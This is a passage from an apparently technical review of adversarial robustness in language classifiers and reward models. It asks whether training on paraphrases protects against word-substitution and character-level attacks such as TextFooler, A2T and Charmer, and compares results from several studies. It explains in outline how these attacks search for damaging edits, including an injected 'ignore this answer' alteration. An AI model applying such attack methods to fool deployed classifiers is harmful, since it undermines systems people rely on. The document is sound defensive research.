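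The test sets are also fixed, so they may not show how a classifier would do under a fresh attack. Yoo and Qi trained BERT on word substitutions in single sentences from film reviews. The trained model correctly classified 57.6% of 1,000 TextFooler examples that had fooled an ordinary BERT. But when they ran TextFooler again, this time against the trained model, the attack succeeded 90.6% of the time, compared with 91.6% before the training. A fresh attack on the CAT-Gen classifiers might also find weaknesses that the fixed sets miss, but it would change the conclusion about transfer only if the CAT-Gen-trained classifier did better relative to the others.

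The 43-point gain on CAT-Gen's own attacks may come partly from a shortcut. Wang and colleagues kept only rewrites that the original classifier got wrong, and they assumed that the sentiment was unchanged. But in the phone-case review, "only switched" had become "only problem", which makes a positive review sound less positive. If many rewrites shifted the sentiment like this, a classifier could score well by recognising CAT-Gen's slightly garbled style and reversing its usual answer, a shortcut that would not help against TextFooler.

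CAT-Gen's rewrites aren't strict paraphrases, since a review of a phone case does not mean the same as a review of a knife. To move a review between categories, the generator mainly has to change words about the product, while TextFooler targets words that carry the sentiment. A paraphraser that often swapped "pleasurable" for "enjoyable" might prepare a classifier better for TextFooler. The CAT-Gen table is good evidence that training on varied rewrites need not protect against word substitution, but it doesn't show whether the same holds for back-translation or other true paraphrases.

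### Back-translation against fresh attacks

Yoo and Qi's study is one of the best tests available because it includes back-translation as a comparison. They designed a word-substitution attack called A2T to be fast enough for use during training. A2T finds the important words in a single step by calculating how sensitive the loss is to each, rather than by deleting words one at a time. Together with a smaller model for checking similarity, this cut the time needed to attack 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 seconds to 5,988. This let them generate new adversarial examples before each of three passes through the training data.

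They also built a variant, A2T-MLM, that uses BERT to choose replacement words that fit the context. These replacements read smoothly but often change the text's meaning. For comparison, they trained other models with about as many added examples, made by translating English sentences into German and back. They trained each model with three seeds and generated new attacks against it from 1,000 test texts.

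The table gives A2T's success rate in per cent after each kind of training. SNLI consists of sentence pairs based on photo captions, and the model judges whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The last two columns are transfer ratios, with ordinary training as the baseline.

| Model and test texts | Ordinary | Back-translation | A2T-MLM | A2T | Ratio, back-translation | Ratio, A2T-MLM |
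|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full film reviews | 42.9 | 33.1 | 34.5 | 12.7 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| BERT, film-review sentences | 20.9 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 13.2 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| BERT, Yelp reviews | 25.4 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 11.5 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| BERT, SNLI | 53.3 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 15.6 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa, full film reviews | 34.3 | 28.9 | 19.5 | 12.4 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| RoBERTa, film-review sentences | 18.6 | 18.3 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
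| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 19.9 | 16.1 | 13.0 | 7.6 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 48.4 | 48.6 | 40.3 | 8.3 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Training on back-translations lowered the attack's success rate in seven of the eight rows, so paraphrases can give some protection against word substitution. The protection was small, and training on a different word-level attack gave about twice as much. Against A2T, the average transfer ratio was 0.17 for back-translation and 0.34 for A2T-MLM training. Against A2T-MLM, it was 0.11 for back-translation and 0.24 for A2T training.

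Back-translation produced these gains without ever lowering accuracy on unattacked text by more than 0.8 points. The gains may not all come from paraphrasing, though. On full film reviews, both BERT and RoBERTa did better against both attacks after training with SSMBA, a method that blanks out some words and uses a language model to fill the gaps. The models may have improved because they were trained on a wider range of words in each context, whether or not the new sentences were good paraphrases. On film-review sentences, SSMBA made both models slightly more vulnerable to A2T, so the benefit is not dependable.

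Yoo and Qi also set strict limits on how far A2T could change a text, which is why it fooled ordinary BERT on only 20.9% of film-review sentences. They ran four harsher or less familiar attacks too, but only against models trained on word substitutions. The figures below give each attack's success rate against BERT, in per cent, before and after A2T training. PSO searches with a swarm of candidate texts, and HowNet is a dictionary that breaks words into basic units of meaning.

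| Attack | Source of replacement words | Full film reviews | Film-review sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonym vectors, as in A2T | 85.0 → 66.0 | 91.6 → 90.6 |
| BAE | BERT's suggestions | 60.5 → 46.7 | 52.6 → 51.5 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 87.5 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 80.4 |
| PSO | HowNet | 43.8 → 16.5 | 81.6 → 73.2 |

On full reviews, training on one word-level attack helped against all four others, including the two that use different dictionaries, so shared vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The classifier may have learned to depend less on any single word. Across both models, all four datasets and both kinds of word-level training, the attack success rate fell in 59 of 64 comparisons. The worst exception was BERT on Yelp, where A2T-MLM training raised TextFooler's success rate from 55.9% to 67.7%.

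On single sentences, however, A2T training helped against TextFooler by only one point, even though A2T and TextFooler use the same synonyms. TextFooler has looser limits, so it can keep searching until it finds a replacement that works. If A2T training barely helps here, training on back-translations probably helps even less.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found that protection spreads among word-level attacks, this time in models that rank documents or rate answers. Training these models against word swaps at increasing strength made them steadily harder to fool with three kinds of swap, including one that uses a language model's suggestions. The training did not reliably help when an attacker inserted extra content.

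### Paraphrases and synonyms apart

Classifiers can also be trained on paraphrases and word substitutions together. In *MPAT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this and then removed one component at a time, which shows how much the paraphrases contribute.

MPAT parses a sentence into phrases and rewrites each phrase of two or more words in place, so "This movie" might become "This film". It discards results that a language model scores as less natural than the original. In the remaining sentences, it replaces 35% of the words with synonyms from WordNet. The classifier trains on one of these altered sentences instead of the original. MPAT also slightly shifts the numbers that represent each word, in the direction that most increases the loss, and adds a penalty when the classifier represents the original and altered sentences differently.

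The table compares models trained only on MPAT's paraphrases with models trained only on its synonyms. Zhang and colleagues don't name the attack in this part of the paper, but most of the figures for the full method match their results for PWWS, so the table uses their PWWS figures for the undefended models. LSTM and Bi-LSTM are recurrent networks, and ESIM is an older network for sentence pairs. Columns two to four give attack success rates in per cent.

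| Model and test texts | Undefended | Paraphrases only | Synonyms only | Ratio from success rates | Ratio from accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, film reviews | 76.1 | 55.5 | 12.4 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Bi-LSTM, film reviews | 71.6 | 50.4 | 11.7 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| WordCNN, film reviews | 59.5 | 53.5 | 12.6 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| BERT, film reviews | 44.6 | 40.3 | 18.6 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| LSTM, news | 34.3 | 33.4 | 10.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
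| Bi-LSTM, news | 35.6 | 32.2 | 10.2 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| WordCNN, news | 37.3 | 36.6 | 10.2 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| BERT, news | 33.9 | 19.9 | 11.5 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| ESIM, SNLI | 24.1 | 17.6 | 15.8 | 0.78 | 1.42 |
| BERT, SNLI | 29.2 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 0.93 | 0.70 |

The last column uses the models' accuracy under attack, because the paper's two measures don't always match. For BERT on news, paraphrase training cut the attack success rate by 14 points but raised accuracy under attack by only 1.5, from 71.8% to 73.3%, while training on synonyms raised it to 85.0%. The ratio of 0.63 based on attack success rate is therefore weak evidence of protection. Over the eight rows for film reviews and news, the average ratio is about 0.2 by either measure, close to that for back-translation in Yoo and Qi's experiment.

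SNLI looks like an exception, since training on paraphrases works nearly as well there as training on synonyms, or better. Its sentences are very short, about eight words on average in TextFooler's tests. Rewriting one phrase of such a short sentence is close to swapping a word. For example, rewriting "This movie" as "This film" changes only one word. The paraphrase-trained models had therefore in effect been trained on something like the attack.

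MPAT's synonyms also have an advantage, because the training examples and the PWWS attack both take synonyms from WordNet. An attack that used a different source would probably reduce the benefit of synonym training, which would raise the ratio even though the paraphrases were no more useful.

The attack seems weaker than in other studies. PWWS fooled Zhang and colleagues' undefended BERT on 44.6% of film reviews, and Yoo and Qi's on 87.5%. Zhang and colleagues created adversarial examples from 1,000 texts per dataset but do not say whether they created new ones for each defended model. If they reused a fixed set, all the defences would look stronger than they are.

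Their experiment also shows the effect of adding paraphrases when a model already trains on synonyms and shifted word representations. For LSTM on film reviews, adding paraphrases lowered the attack success rate from 10.3% to 10.0%. For BERT, the rate fell from 18.2% to 17.0% on film reviews but rose from 10.2% to 12.9% on news. The rate fell in eight of the ten cases, usually by less than two points. Figures for the same model can differ by more than that within the paper, which lists the full method's success rate for BERT on film reviews as 17.0% in one table and 11.7% in another. A developer who expects word-substitution attacks would do well to add synonyms to the training set before paraphrases.

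### Paraphrasers that aim at the classifier

If sampled paraphrases miss the worst cases, one remedy is to train the paraphraser to find them. Kassem and Saad (2024) do this with a method called TPRL in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*. They first trained Google's language model FLAN-T5 on about 77,000 pairs of paraphrases, leaving out pairs that shared more than half their words. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase a reward score. Half the reward came from lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct label, and half came from keeping the meaning, which another model judged by checking whether the original and the paraphrase implied each other.

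Kassem and Saad used the finished paraphraser to rewrite the training texts and discarded paraphrases that scored poorly for preserving meaning. They added the rest to the training data and trained a new classifier. Averaged over five classifiers, accuracy on TPRL's own attacks rose from 37.7% to 45.4%. Without reinforcement learning, the same paraphraser fooled the classifiers much less often, and they got about 70% of its test paraphrases right before any extra training. Part of this gap comes from a difference in tasks, because the meaning filter removed the version without reinforcement learning from several of them.

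These tests use the same type of attack in training and evaluation, and none of them evaluates word substitution. Kassem and Saad compare TPRL with other sentence-level methods but do not report attacks by TextFooler or similar methods. They call the paraphraser's strategy universal, by which they mean that examples aimed at one classifier can help train another. They support this with accuracy on unaltered text, not with tests of robustness.

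TPRL might still transfer better than back-translation because it targets a classifier's weaknesses. However, its reward for preserved meaning and its fluency checks make transfer less likely. Many of TextFooler's successes contain a slightly wrong word, like "endure" at the end of the film review. A good paraphraser learns to avoid such sentences, so it may never produce the examples that would prepare a classifier for TextFooler's attacks.

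Even TPRL's paraphrases were not reliably valid. Human judges found that 72% of 36 TPRL paraphrases from film reviews had kept their sentiment, compared with 51.5% of 33 SCPN paraphrases. Training on SCPN's paraphrases made some classifiers much less accurate. RoBERTa-large's accuracy on unaltered film-review sentences fell from 93.7% to 49.9%, no better than chance. It had evidently failed to learn the task, so any measure of its robustness would be meaningless.

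### Tests with newer generators

No study yet seems to have directly tested whether training on paraphrases from a current language model protects classifiers against TextFooler, BAE or the similar BERT-Attack, with an undefended model and a matched control for comparison. *destroR* ran TextFooler and BAE against paraphrase-trained Bangla models but lacks figures for undefended models. Much of the other recent work concerns detectors of machine-written text, and those results are only a loose guide to how sentiment classifiers would perform.

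*DeBERTa-ConPara*, a detector from 2026, is trained partly on paraphrases by a small FLAN-T5 model, but only those with a similarity score of at least 0.85 to the original. Strict filters tend to keep the paraphrases closest to the original, so this one could make the training more useful against word substitution and less useful against a paraphraser that restructures sentences.

In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, a 2025 competition for detectors, participants had the code for the attacks and could train on them. Paraphrases and synonym swaps were still among the three hardest attacks to resist. The organisers suggest that simple clean-up of the text can't undo either one, and that a detector has to learn what the altered text looks like. Even direct training left detectors vulnerable, so a high transfer ratio against synonym swaps would not guarantee much protection.

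Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, tried to get broad protection from word substitutions alone. Citing an earlier finding that detectors defend poorly against attacks missing from their training, they trained the attacker and the detector together. At each step, the attacker replaces important words, the detector learns from the result, and the attacker adapts. Across sixteen kinds of alteration and attack, the average attack success rate was 5.53%, only 0.67 points lower than with the best earlier defence. The average doesn't show how much protection carried over to paraphrases, but it suggests that training against an adaptive attacker is not a dramatic improvement on existing methods.

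*MixAT*, a 2025 study of chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests, found that training on rephrased requests alone protected well against other rephrasings but much less well against different types of attack. Protection was broader when the training also slightly shifted the numbers a language model uses to represent each rephrased request, in whatever direction most weakened the model's refusal. The shifted numbers need not correspond to any real word, so this kind of change, called a continuous perturbation, is not limited to a paraphraser's vocabulary.

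MPAT also shifts word representations. On film reviews, those shifts alone did little for its recurrent networks but raised BERT's accuracy under attack from 59.4% to 70.4%, while paraphrases alone raised it to 60.4%. Combining shifts with paraphrases may therefore be worth trying on a pretrained classifier, though refusing a request is a different task from sorting a review. Shifting representations also takes less computing time than a word-by-word search, because it needs no list of synonyms and no separate query for each replacement.

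## Character-level edits and other surface changes

Paraphrasers replace words but rarely misspell them, so paraphrase training adds almost no text that looks like a character-level attack. An experiment on questions about tables found no clear protection against typos, and one on reward models found protection against a wide range of surface changes, but both results are weaker than they first appear.

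### How a typo reaches the classifier

A classifier such as BERT processes text as pieces from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A program called a tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces, and the network looks up a learned list of numbers for each one. Common words have their own pieces. BERT's tokeniser builds any other string from fragments, matching the longest ones first. The table shows how it might cut three versions of a phrase from the film review. The last split is illustrative, since the exact fragments depend on the tokeniser.

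| Text | Pieces |
|---|---|
| there is no pleasure | there / is / no / pleasure |
| there is no enjoyment | there / is / no / enjoyment |
| there is no plesaure | there / is / no / pl / es / au / re |

"Pleasure" and "enjoyment" appear in similar contexts in ordinary text, so their vectors are already related after pretraining. The misspelling "plesaure" is split into fragments that are also common, but mostly in words unrelated to pleasure. The network has to infer the intended word from a sequence of fragments it has rarely seen.

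Training on more paraphrases gives a classifier no practice with character-level edits. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) note in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* that when language models paraphrase training instructions, the results are high quality, with minimal noise.

Paraphrase training may still give some indirect protection, because a classifier trained on many rewordings may depend less on any one word. It could still classify the review as negative from "watching a child suffer" when "pleasure" is unreadable. This would help most against a single random typo and less against an attacker who damages several important words.

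### A test on questions about tables

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, tested whether training RoBERTa-large on one kind of alteration protects it against others. The model receives a table of facts and a statement, and decides whether the table supports the statement, contradicts it or does neither. After training the model normally, they trained separate copies on 500 more examples each, using one kind of alteration per copy, and tested every copy on all five kinds.

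For a table about a comic series, the character edits turned "wrote" into "wotte" and "comic" into "comci", and the paraphrases reworded the statement. The other three alterations often change the correct answer, for example by turning "is a long-term comic series" into "isn't a long-term comic series". The results table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Extra training | Character edits | Paraphrases | Negation | Numbers | Places | Ordinary test |
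|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 67.1 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 72.7 |
| Character edits | 59.2 | 68.3 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 75.3 |
| Paraphrases | 58.3 | 66.8 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 73.6 |
| Negation | 52.8 | 62.4 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 66.9 |
| Numbers | 47.3 | 57.6 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 62.1 |
| Places | 47.4 | 53.5 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 55.8 |
| All five, average of five runs | 57.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.0 | 80.5 | 72.6 |

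Paraphrase training raised accuracy on character edits by 1 point, or ten more correct answers out of 1,000. (The paper's appendix gives 500 test examples, but a score of 57.3% is impossible with 500.) Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points. The margin for the difference between two models depends on how many answers changed. If 100 answers switched between right and wrong, it would be about 2 points. The 1-point gain could easily be chance, but the true gain could also be 2 or 3 points.

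Training on character edits raised accuracy on other character edits by 1.9 points, little more than the 1.0-point gain from paraphrase training. Both gains are within the margin of error, so the transfer ratio of 0.53 (1.0/1.9) is not evidence of substantial transfer. Paraphrase training also produced no measurable improvement in accuracy on paraphrases, so the experiment can't show whether protection against paraphrases transfers to typos.

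Paraphrase training lowered accuracy on negated statements by 6.1 points. This drop is harder to dismiss because it exceeds the margin of error of about 4 points that would apply if the two scores were independent. A model that learns to give reworded statements the same answer may also learn to overlook a "not". But training on character edits lowered the same score by 3.2 points, so the problem may not be specific to paraphrases. Each of these rows also seems to come from a single training run, and another seed might give a different result.

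Training on 500 examples raised accuracy by 25 points on negation, 18 on numbers and 16 on places, so the small number of examples does not fully explain the lack of progress on typos and paraphrases. But some of those gains may come from a shortcut. Changing a number or a place often makes a true statement false, so a model could improve by answering "contradicted" more often. This would explain why training on numbers also raised accuracy on places by 12.8 points while lowering it on the ordinary test by more than 10. Although the transfer ratio from numbers to places is 0.81, a developer would not want a model that loses so much accuracy on the ordinary test.

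Gupta and colleagues also trained one model on all five alterations together, with 500 examples of each. Average accuracy across the five rose by 8.5 points. All of this gain came from negation, numbers and places, while accuracy on character edits fell by 0.3 points and on paraphrases by 1.5. Smaller mixtures, with 100 to 400 examples of each kind, did not beat the original model on typos or paraphrases either. A reader who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the mixture had made the model robust to typos.

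They then tested the model trained on the mixture against a change it had not been trained on, swapping nearby words in about 100 statements. They report that more mixed training made the model more robust, as accuracy rose from 73.4% with 100 examples of each kind to 74.6% with 500, a difference of about one statement. The model without any of this training scored 79%. With so few statements, even that larger gap could be chance, but there is no evidence in these results that mixed training helped.

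A separate experiment gave GPT-3.5 examples in the prompt instead of retraining it. With six worked examples of unaltered statements, GPT-3.5 judged 63.0% of misspelled statements correctly. The score was 59.0% when the researchers replaced three of the six with paraphrased examples and explained paraphrasing, and 67.6% when they used misspelled examples and explained typos. Each test used only 300 statements, so each score has a margin of error of more than 5 points. Compared with the six unaltered examples, the paraphrased examples gave no evidence of helping with typos. The paraphrase prompt appears to help in Gupta and colleagues' comparison because they use a less fair baseline, a prompt with no worked examples, which scored 51.0%.

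### The reward model that improved on other changes

The main positive result comes from Wu and colleagues, whose reward model scores chatbot answers. They trained it on answers that people had rated, and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each answer. They tried two ways of using the paraphrases. If R(*y*) is the model's score for an answer, R(*y*′) its score for the paraphrase and *s* the human rating, the losses are:

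**Extra examples:** (R(*y*) − *s*)² + (R(*y*′) − *s*)²

**Consistency penalty:** (R(*y*) − *s*)² + α · (R(*y*) − R(*y*′))²

The standard model uses only the first term, (R(*y*) − *s*)². The researchers set α to 10, so disagreement between the two scores counts heavily. If people rated an answer 4, and the model scores it 3 and its paraphrase 2, training with extra examples pushes both scores up towards 4. Training with the penalty instead raises the paraphrase's score but lowers the original's, because the pull towards agreement is ten times as strong as the pull towards the rating. Later updates can correct the drop in the original's score.

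The test measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher score, before and after the researchers alter the text. Guessing would be right half the time. "Chat Hard" contains conversations where the difference between good and bad answers is subtle. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Questions and training | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered | Drop, paraphrases | Drop, other changes |
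|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat, extra examples | 93.0 | 80.8 | 3.1 | 12.7 |
| Chat, penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
| Chat Hard, standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard, extra examples | 67.5 | 54.6 | 6.8 | 13.3 |
| Chat Hard, penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety, standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety, extra examples | 79.8 | 72.6 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
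| Safety, penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning, standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning, extra examples | 85.2 | 67.0 | 4.9 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning, penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that training for robustness to paraphrases generalises to other changes. On Chat Hard, the penalty almost halved the drop caused by other changes, from 17.1 points to 8.9, but barely reduced the drop caused by paraphrases, from 6.6 to 6.4.

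A drop can shrink because the model did better on the altered text or because it did worse on the unaltered text. The next table shows how much each contributed to the improvement due to the penalty, for all the alterations together. Some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Questions | Reduction in the drop | From lower accuracy on unaltered text | From higher accuracy on altered text |
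|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 7.4 | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Chat Hard | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Safety | 3.4 | 5.7 | −2.2 |
| Reasoning | 4.9 | 1.7 | 3.2 |

Altering the questions reduced accuracy by less on both Chat Hard and Safety, but more than half of that improvement on Chat Hard, and all of it on Safety, came from lower accuracy on unaltered questions. On Safety, the model with the smaller drop was less accurate on both altered and unaltered questions. Adding the paraphrases as extra examples helped even less on Chat Hard, where accuracy rose by only 0.5 points on altered text and fell by 3.1 points on unaltered text.

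On Chat Hard, subtracting the drop from the starting accuracy gives about 64.0% on paraphrased questions for the standard model and 60.0% for the paraphrase-trained model. The paraphrase-trained model was less accurate on paraphrases even though its drop was slightly smaller. On Chat, the two models were almost equally accurate on paraphrases, at about 89%, and on Safety the paraphrase-trained model was roughly 2 points more accurate. The paraphrase drops for Reasoning are difficult to interpret because Reasoning consists of mathematics and code, which the paper's list of alterations excludes from paraphrasing.

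Wu and colleagues argue that reward models can overfit to the standard benchmark, so accuracy on altered text is the better measure of quality. They would therefore object to treating the lower starting accuracy as a real loss. The penalty still raised accuracy on altered text by 3 to 4 points in every category except Safety. On Chat Hard, accuracy rose from about 4 to almost 8 points above guessing. These gains are worthwhile, but much smaller than the halved drop suggests.

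They also used the models to choose the best of 64 chatbot answers. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which judged the results, preferred the penalised model's choices to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons, so the lower benchmark accuracy may not matter much in practice. However, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had also written the training paraphrases, and it may favour answers that suit its own style.

The same generator also wrote the test paraphrases, so even the smaller paraphrase drop on Chat doesn't show protection against a different paraphraser. The "other changes" column includes back-translation through Spanish, but averages it with other changes. None of the attacks was adaptive, and the researchers expect adaptive ones to cause larger drops.

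### How much of that gain could come from typos

Besides the paraphrases, the benchmark has 18 alterations for chat questions, six of them character-level. Five are types of typo, such as swapping neighbouring letters or hitting an adjacent key. The sixth replaces letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic "е" for a Latin "e". The two letters look the same to a reader, but a tokeniser processes them as different characters. The other 12 alterations include extra quotation marks, web addresses, instructions in a simple code, and text that the model is told to ignore.

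The paper breaks down results by alteration for ten existing reward models, but not for the paraphrase-trained one. One of the ten, Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model, lost 4 points with keyboard typos, 16 with paraphrases and 32 with lookalike letters. On average, the ten models lost roughly 5 points with each kind of typo and around 30 with lookalike letters, although one model lost 17 points with keyboard typos and another gained 6.

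If the standard model was about as sensitive as these ten, removing every loss from character-level changes would reduce the average drop by roughly (5 × 5 + 30)/18, or 3 points. The actual reduction on Chat was 7.6 points, so by this estimate more than half of it must have come from other alterations, even if paraphrase training completely solved the problem of typos. The average is also consistent with paraphrase training having no effect on typos.

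Part of the gain seems to come from one of those other alterations, which puts the better answer before the question and tells the model to ignore that answer. Wu and colleagues found that the drop from this alteration shrank as they made the penalty stronger. The alteration has little in common with a paraphrase, so the result is better explained by scores becoming steadier in general than by the paraphrases covering such changes.

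### Later work on the same question

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication. The benchmark had not been released, so the team rebuilt it with help from its creators, using 23 alterations. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to rewrite answers so that they are better or worse in a specific respect, such as factual accuracy. It also pairs answers with an unrelated question and trains the reward model to treat them as equally good, which teaches it not to reward length or style alone.

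In one experiment, the researchers replaced these unrelated-question pairs with pairs of an answer and its paraphrase, also marked as equally good. This did better than training without any pairs marked as equal, which supports the finding that paraphrases can make a reward model more robust. But it was not the best version on either the original benchmark or the altered one, probably because a paraphrase can accidentally change the quality of an answer, and because paraphrasing doesn't produce the complex variation found in real use, according to the researchers.

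Crome's main version, which trains on no paraphrase pairs, still improved on most of the alterations. When the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote its training examples, average accuracy on altered text rose from 60.0% with ordinary training to 67.9%. Accuracy on the standard benchmark also rose, from 80.6% to 85.2%, so the drop between the two benchmarks shrank by only 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues' penalty shrank the drop on Chat Hard by 7.9 points, but the penalised model did worse on one version of the text, while Crome did better on both. The two studies used different models and training data, so their gains are not directly comparable, but they show why a shrinking drop is a poor measure by itself. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* makes a similar point about reward models for robots, which can be accurate but unstable under rewording, or stable but consistently wrong.

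A second positive result does include separate figures for character edits. In *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Alpaca, a language model that follows written instructions such as a request to classify a review. They trained it to represent two wordings of an instruction similarly when the text to be classified was the same, and differently when the instruction was the same but the text and correct answer differed. This second part makes it harder for the model to become consistent by ignoring its input.

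Their control is good for measuring the effect of this loss because it is the same model, trained on the same data without the part of the loss that compares representations. The table gives average accuracy over ten datasets, in per cent, and the drop from accuracy on unaltered instructions, in percentage points.

| Test instructions | Control | With comparison loss | Drop, control | Drop, comparison loss |
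|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2 | 71.1 | – | – |
| Character edits | 65.6 | 69.4 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Word substitutions | 63.1 | 67.5 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8 | 68.8 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Paraphrases | 67.9 | 69.4 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

The loss halved the drop in accuracy from character edits without lowering accuracy on unaltered instructions. As on Chat Hard, the drop from paraphrases did not shrink, although the model had trained only on paraphrases. There was little room for improvement, since paraphrases lowered the control's accuracy by only 1.3 points. Still, the result is further evidence that this kind of training can make a model steadier without making it noticeably better at recognising paraphrases.

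Accuracy on misspelled instructions improved less for sentiment classification than it did on average. On SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, it rose from 90.5% to 91.1%. Just over half of the overall improvement came from MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences are paraphrases and accuracy rose from 52.1% to 72.4%.

The edits also affected only the instruction, not the text to be classified. An instruction such as "decide whether this review is positive" is redundant enough that a model can often guess the task even if some words are misspelled, whereas a review may have only one or two words that reveal its sentiment. The training paraphrases came from human-written instruction templates, not from a machine paraphraser. The control was trained on the same paraphrases, so the experiment measures the benefit of the comparison loss, not of the paraphrases themselves.

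Training directly on misspelled instructions does not always bring large gains either. Alajrami and colleagues altered instructions in six ways, including misspelling a quarter of the words, and trained language models on different proportions of altered text. They tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with every instruction altered. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 scored 68.9% after training on clean instructions and 69.2% after training only on altered ones. Random changes to instructions may leave little room for improvement, whereas an attacker can choose the typo that most damages a review.

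### Searching for the worst typo

*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes the adaptive test missing from the experiments above, though with word substitutions instead of paraphrases. It introduces Charmer, the character-level attack that flipped most of Jev's sentiment answers. Charmer inserts a space at each position in the text to find the 20 most sensitive places. At each of these, it tries every possible character, as well as deleting the existing one, and then keeps the edit that most weakens the correct prediction. If the answer doesn't change, it repeats the process.

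They trained BERT on film-review sentences in two ways, once with Charmer's edits and once with word substitutions from an attack called TextGrad. They then ran new attacks on each trained model, using Charmer with a limit of one edit per sentence and TextFooler as the word-level attack. All figures are percentages, and those for the trained models are averages over five runs. The last column is calculated from the other results.

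| BERT's training | Accuracy, unaltered | Success of character attack | Success of word attack | Still correct after character attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.4 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 33.3 |
| Character edits | 87.2 | 20.3 | 95.2 | 69.5 |
| Word substitutions | 80.9 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 26.4 |

Character-level training more than doubled the share of reviews that BERT still classified correctly after a character attack, but it gave no protection against word substitution. Word-level training did not help against character edits either, with a transfer ratio of −3.3/43.7, or −0.08. The success rate of the character attack varied by almost 5 points between runs, so this small negative effect may be due to chance. Accuracy on unaltered text fell by much more, which leaves fewer correct answers after an attack.

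This is only indirect evidence about paraphrases. Word substitutions, like paraphrases, train a classifier to handle correctly spelled alternatives, and in this experiment that did not prepare BERT for misspellings. But paraphrases also vary sentence structure, and TextGrad's substitutions lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by more than 11 points, a larger drop than in any of the back-translation experiments. Training that reduces ordinary accuracy less might transfer slightly better.

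Correcting the spelling before classification is another possible defence, but the Charmer attack often gets past it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested Charmer on a BERT classifier whose input first went through Pruthi and colleagues' word-recognition program. When Charmer had to follow rules such as leaving the first and last letters alone, its success rate fell from 96.7% to 70.3%. Without those rules, it fooled the defended classifier every time. Another defence, which gives similarly spelled words the same code, held Charmer's success rate to 1.0% under the rules. The rate rose to 98.1% once the attacker could also use characters other than lowercase English letters.

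None of these experiments runs a fresh character-level attack on both a paraphrase-trained text classifier and a matched control. With Charmer, attacking 1,000 sentences would take about 21 minutes per model, based on its average of 1.27 seconds per film-review sentence against BERT on one A100 graphics processor.

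## What the results say about the coverage of paraphrase generators

Transfer to other attacks is an unreliable measure of a paraphrase generator's coverage, meaning the share of a sentence's real meaning-preserving variants that the generator can produce. When paraphrase training fails to protect a classifier against typos, the obvious explanation is that paraphrasers don't make typos. But poor transfer can also occur when the generator covers an attack's changes, and good transfer can occur when it misses them.

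### The set of sentences a generator can produce

Researchers call the permitted changes to an input *x* its perturbation set, S(*x*). It holds every altered version of *x* on which the model should give the same answer. A developer can define such a set for synonyms by listing them, but nobody can list every faithful rewording of a film review. Training on paraphrases in effect lets a generator define the set. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, gave this idea a formal definition for images:

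**S(*x*) = {*g*(*z*, *x*) : ‖*z*‖ ≤ ε}**

Here *g* is the generator, and *z* is a list of numbers that controls how it alters *x*. The condition ‖*z*‖ ≤ ε keeps those numbers within a fixed range, and each permitted *z* gives one altered input.

Text generators have less tidy controls. SCPN's main control is the template, so with ten templates the set has at most ten members. For back-translation, the controls are the intermediate language and the choice among candidate translations. A prompted language model is controlled by its prompt, its temperature and the random numbers that pick each word. Random sampling gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so without an explicit limit, such as a hundred fixed seeds, the set would contain nearly every string, including sentences that mean the opposite of the original.

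Wong and Kolter propose two conditions for a good set. Both require real examples of the change, each pairing an original *x* with an altered version *x̃*.

**Necessary subset:** S(*x*) contains some *x*′ whose distance from *x̃* is at most δ.

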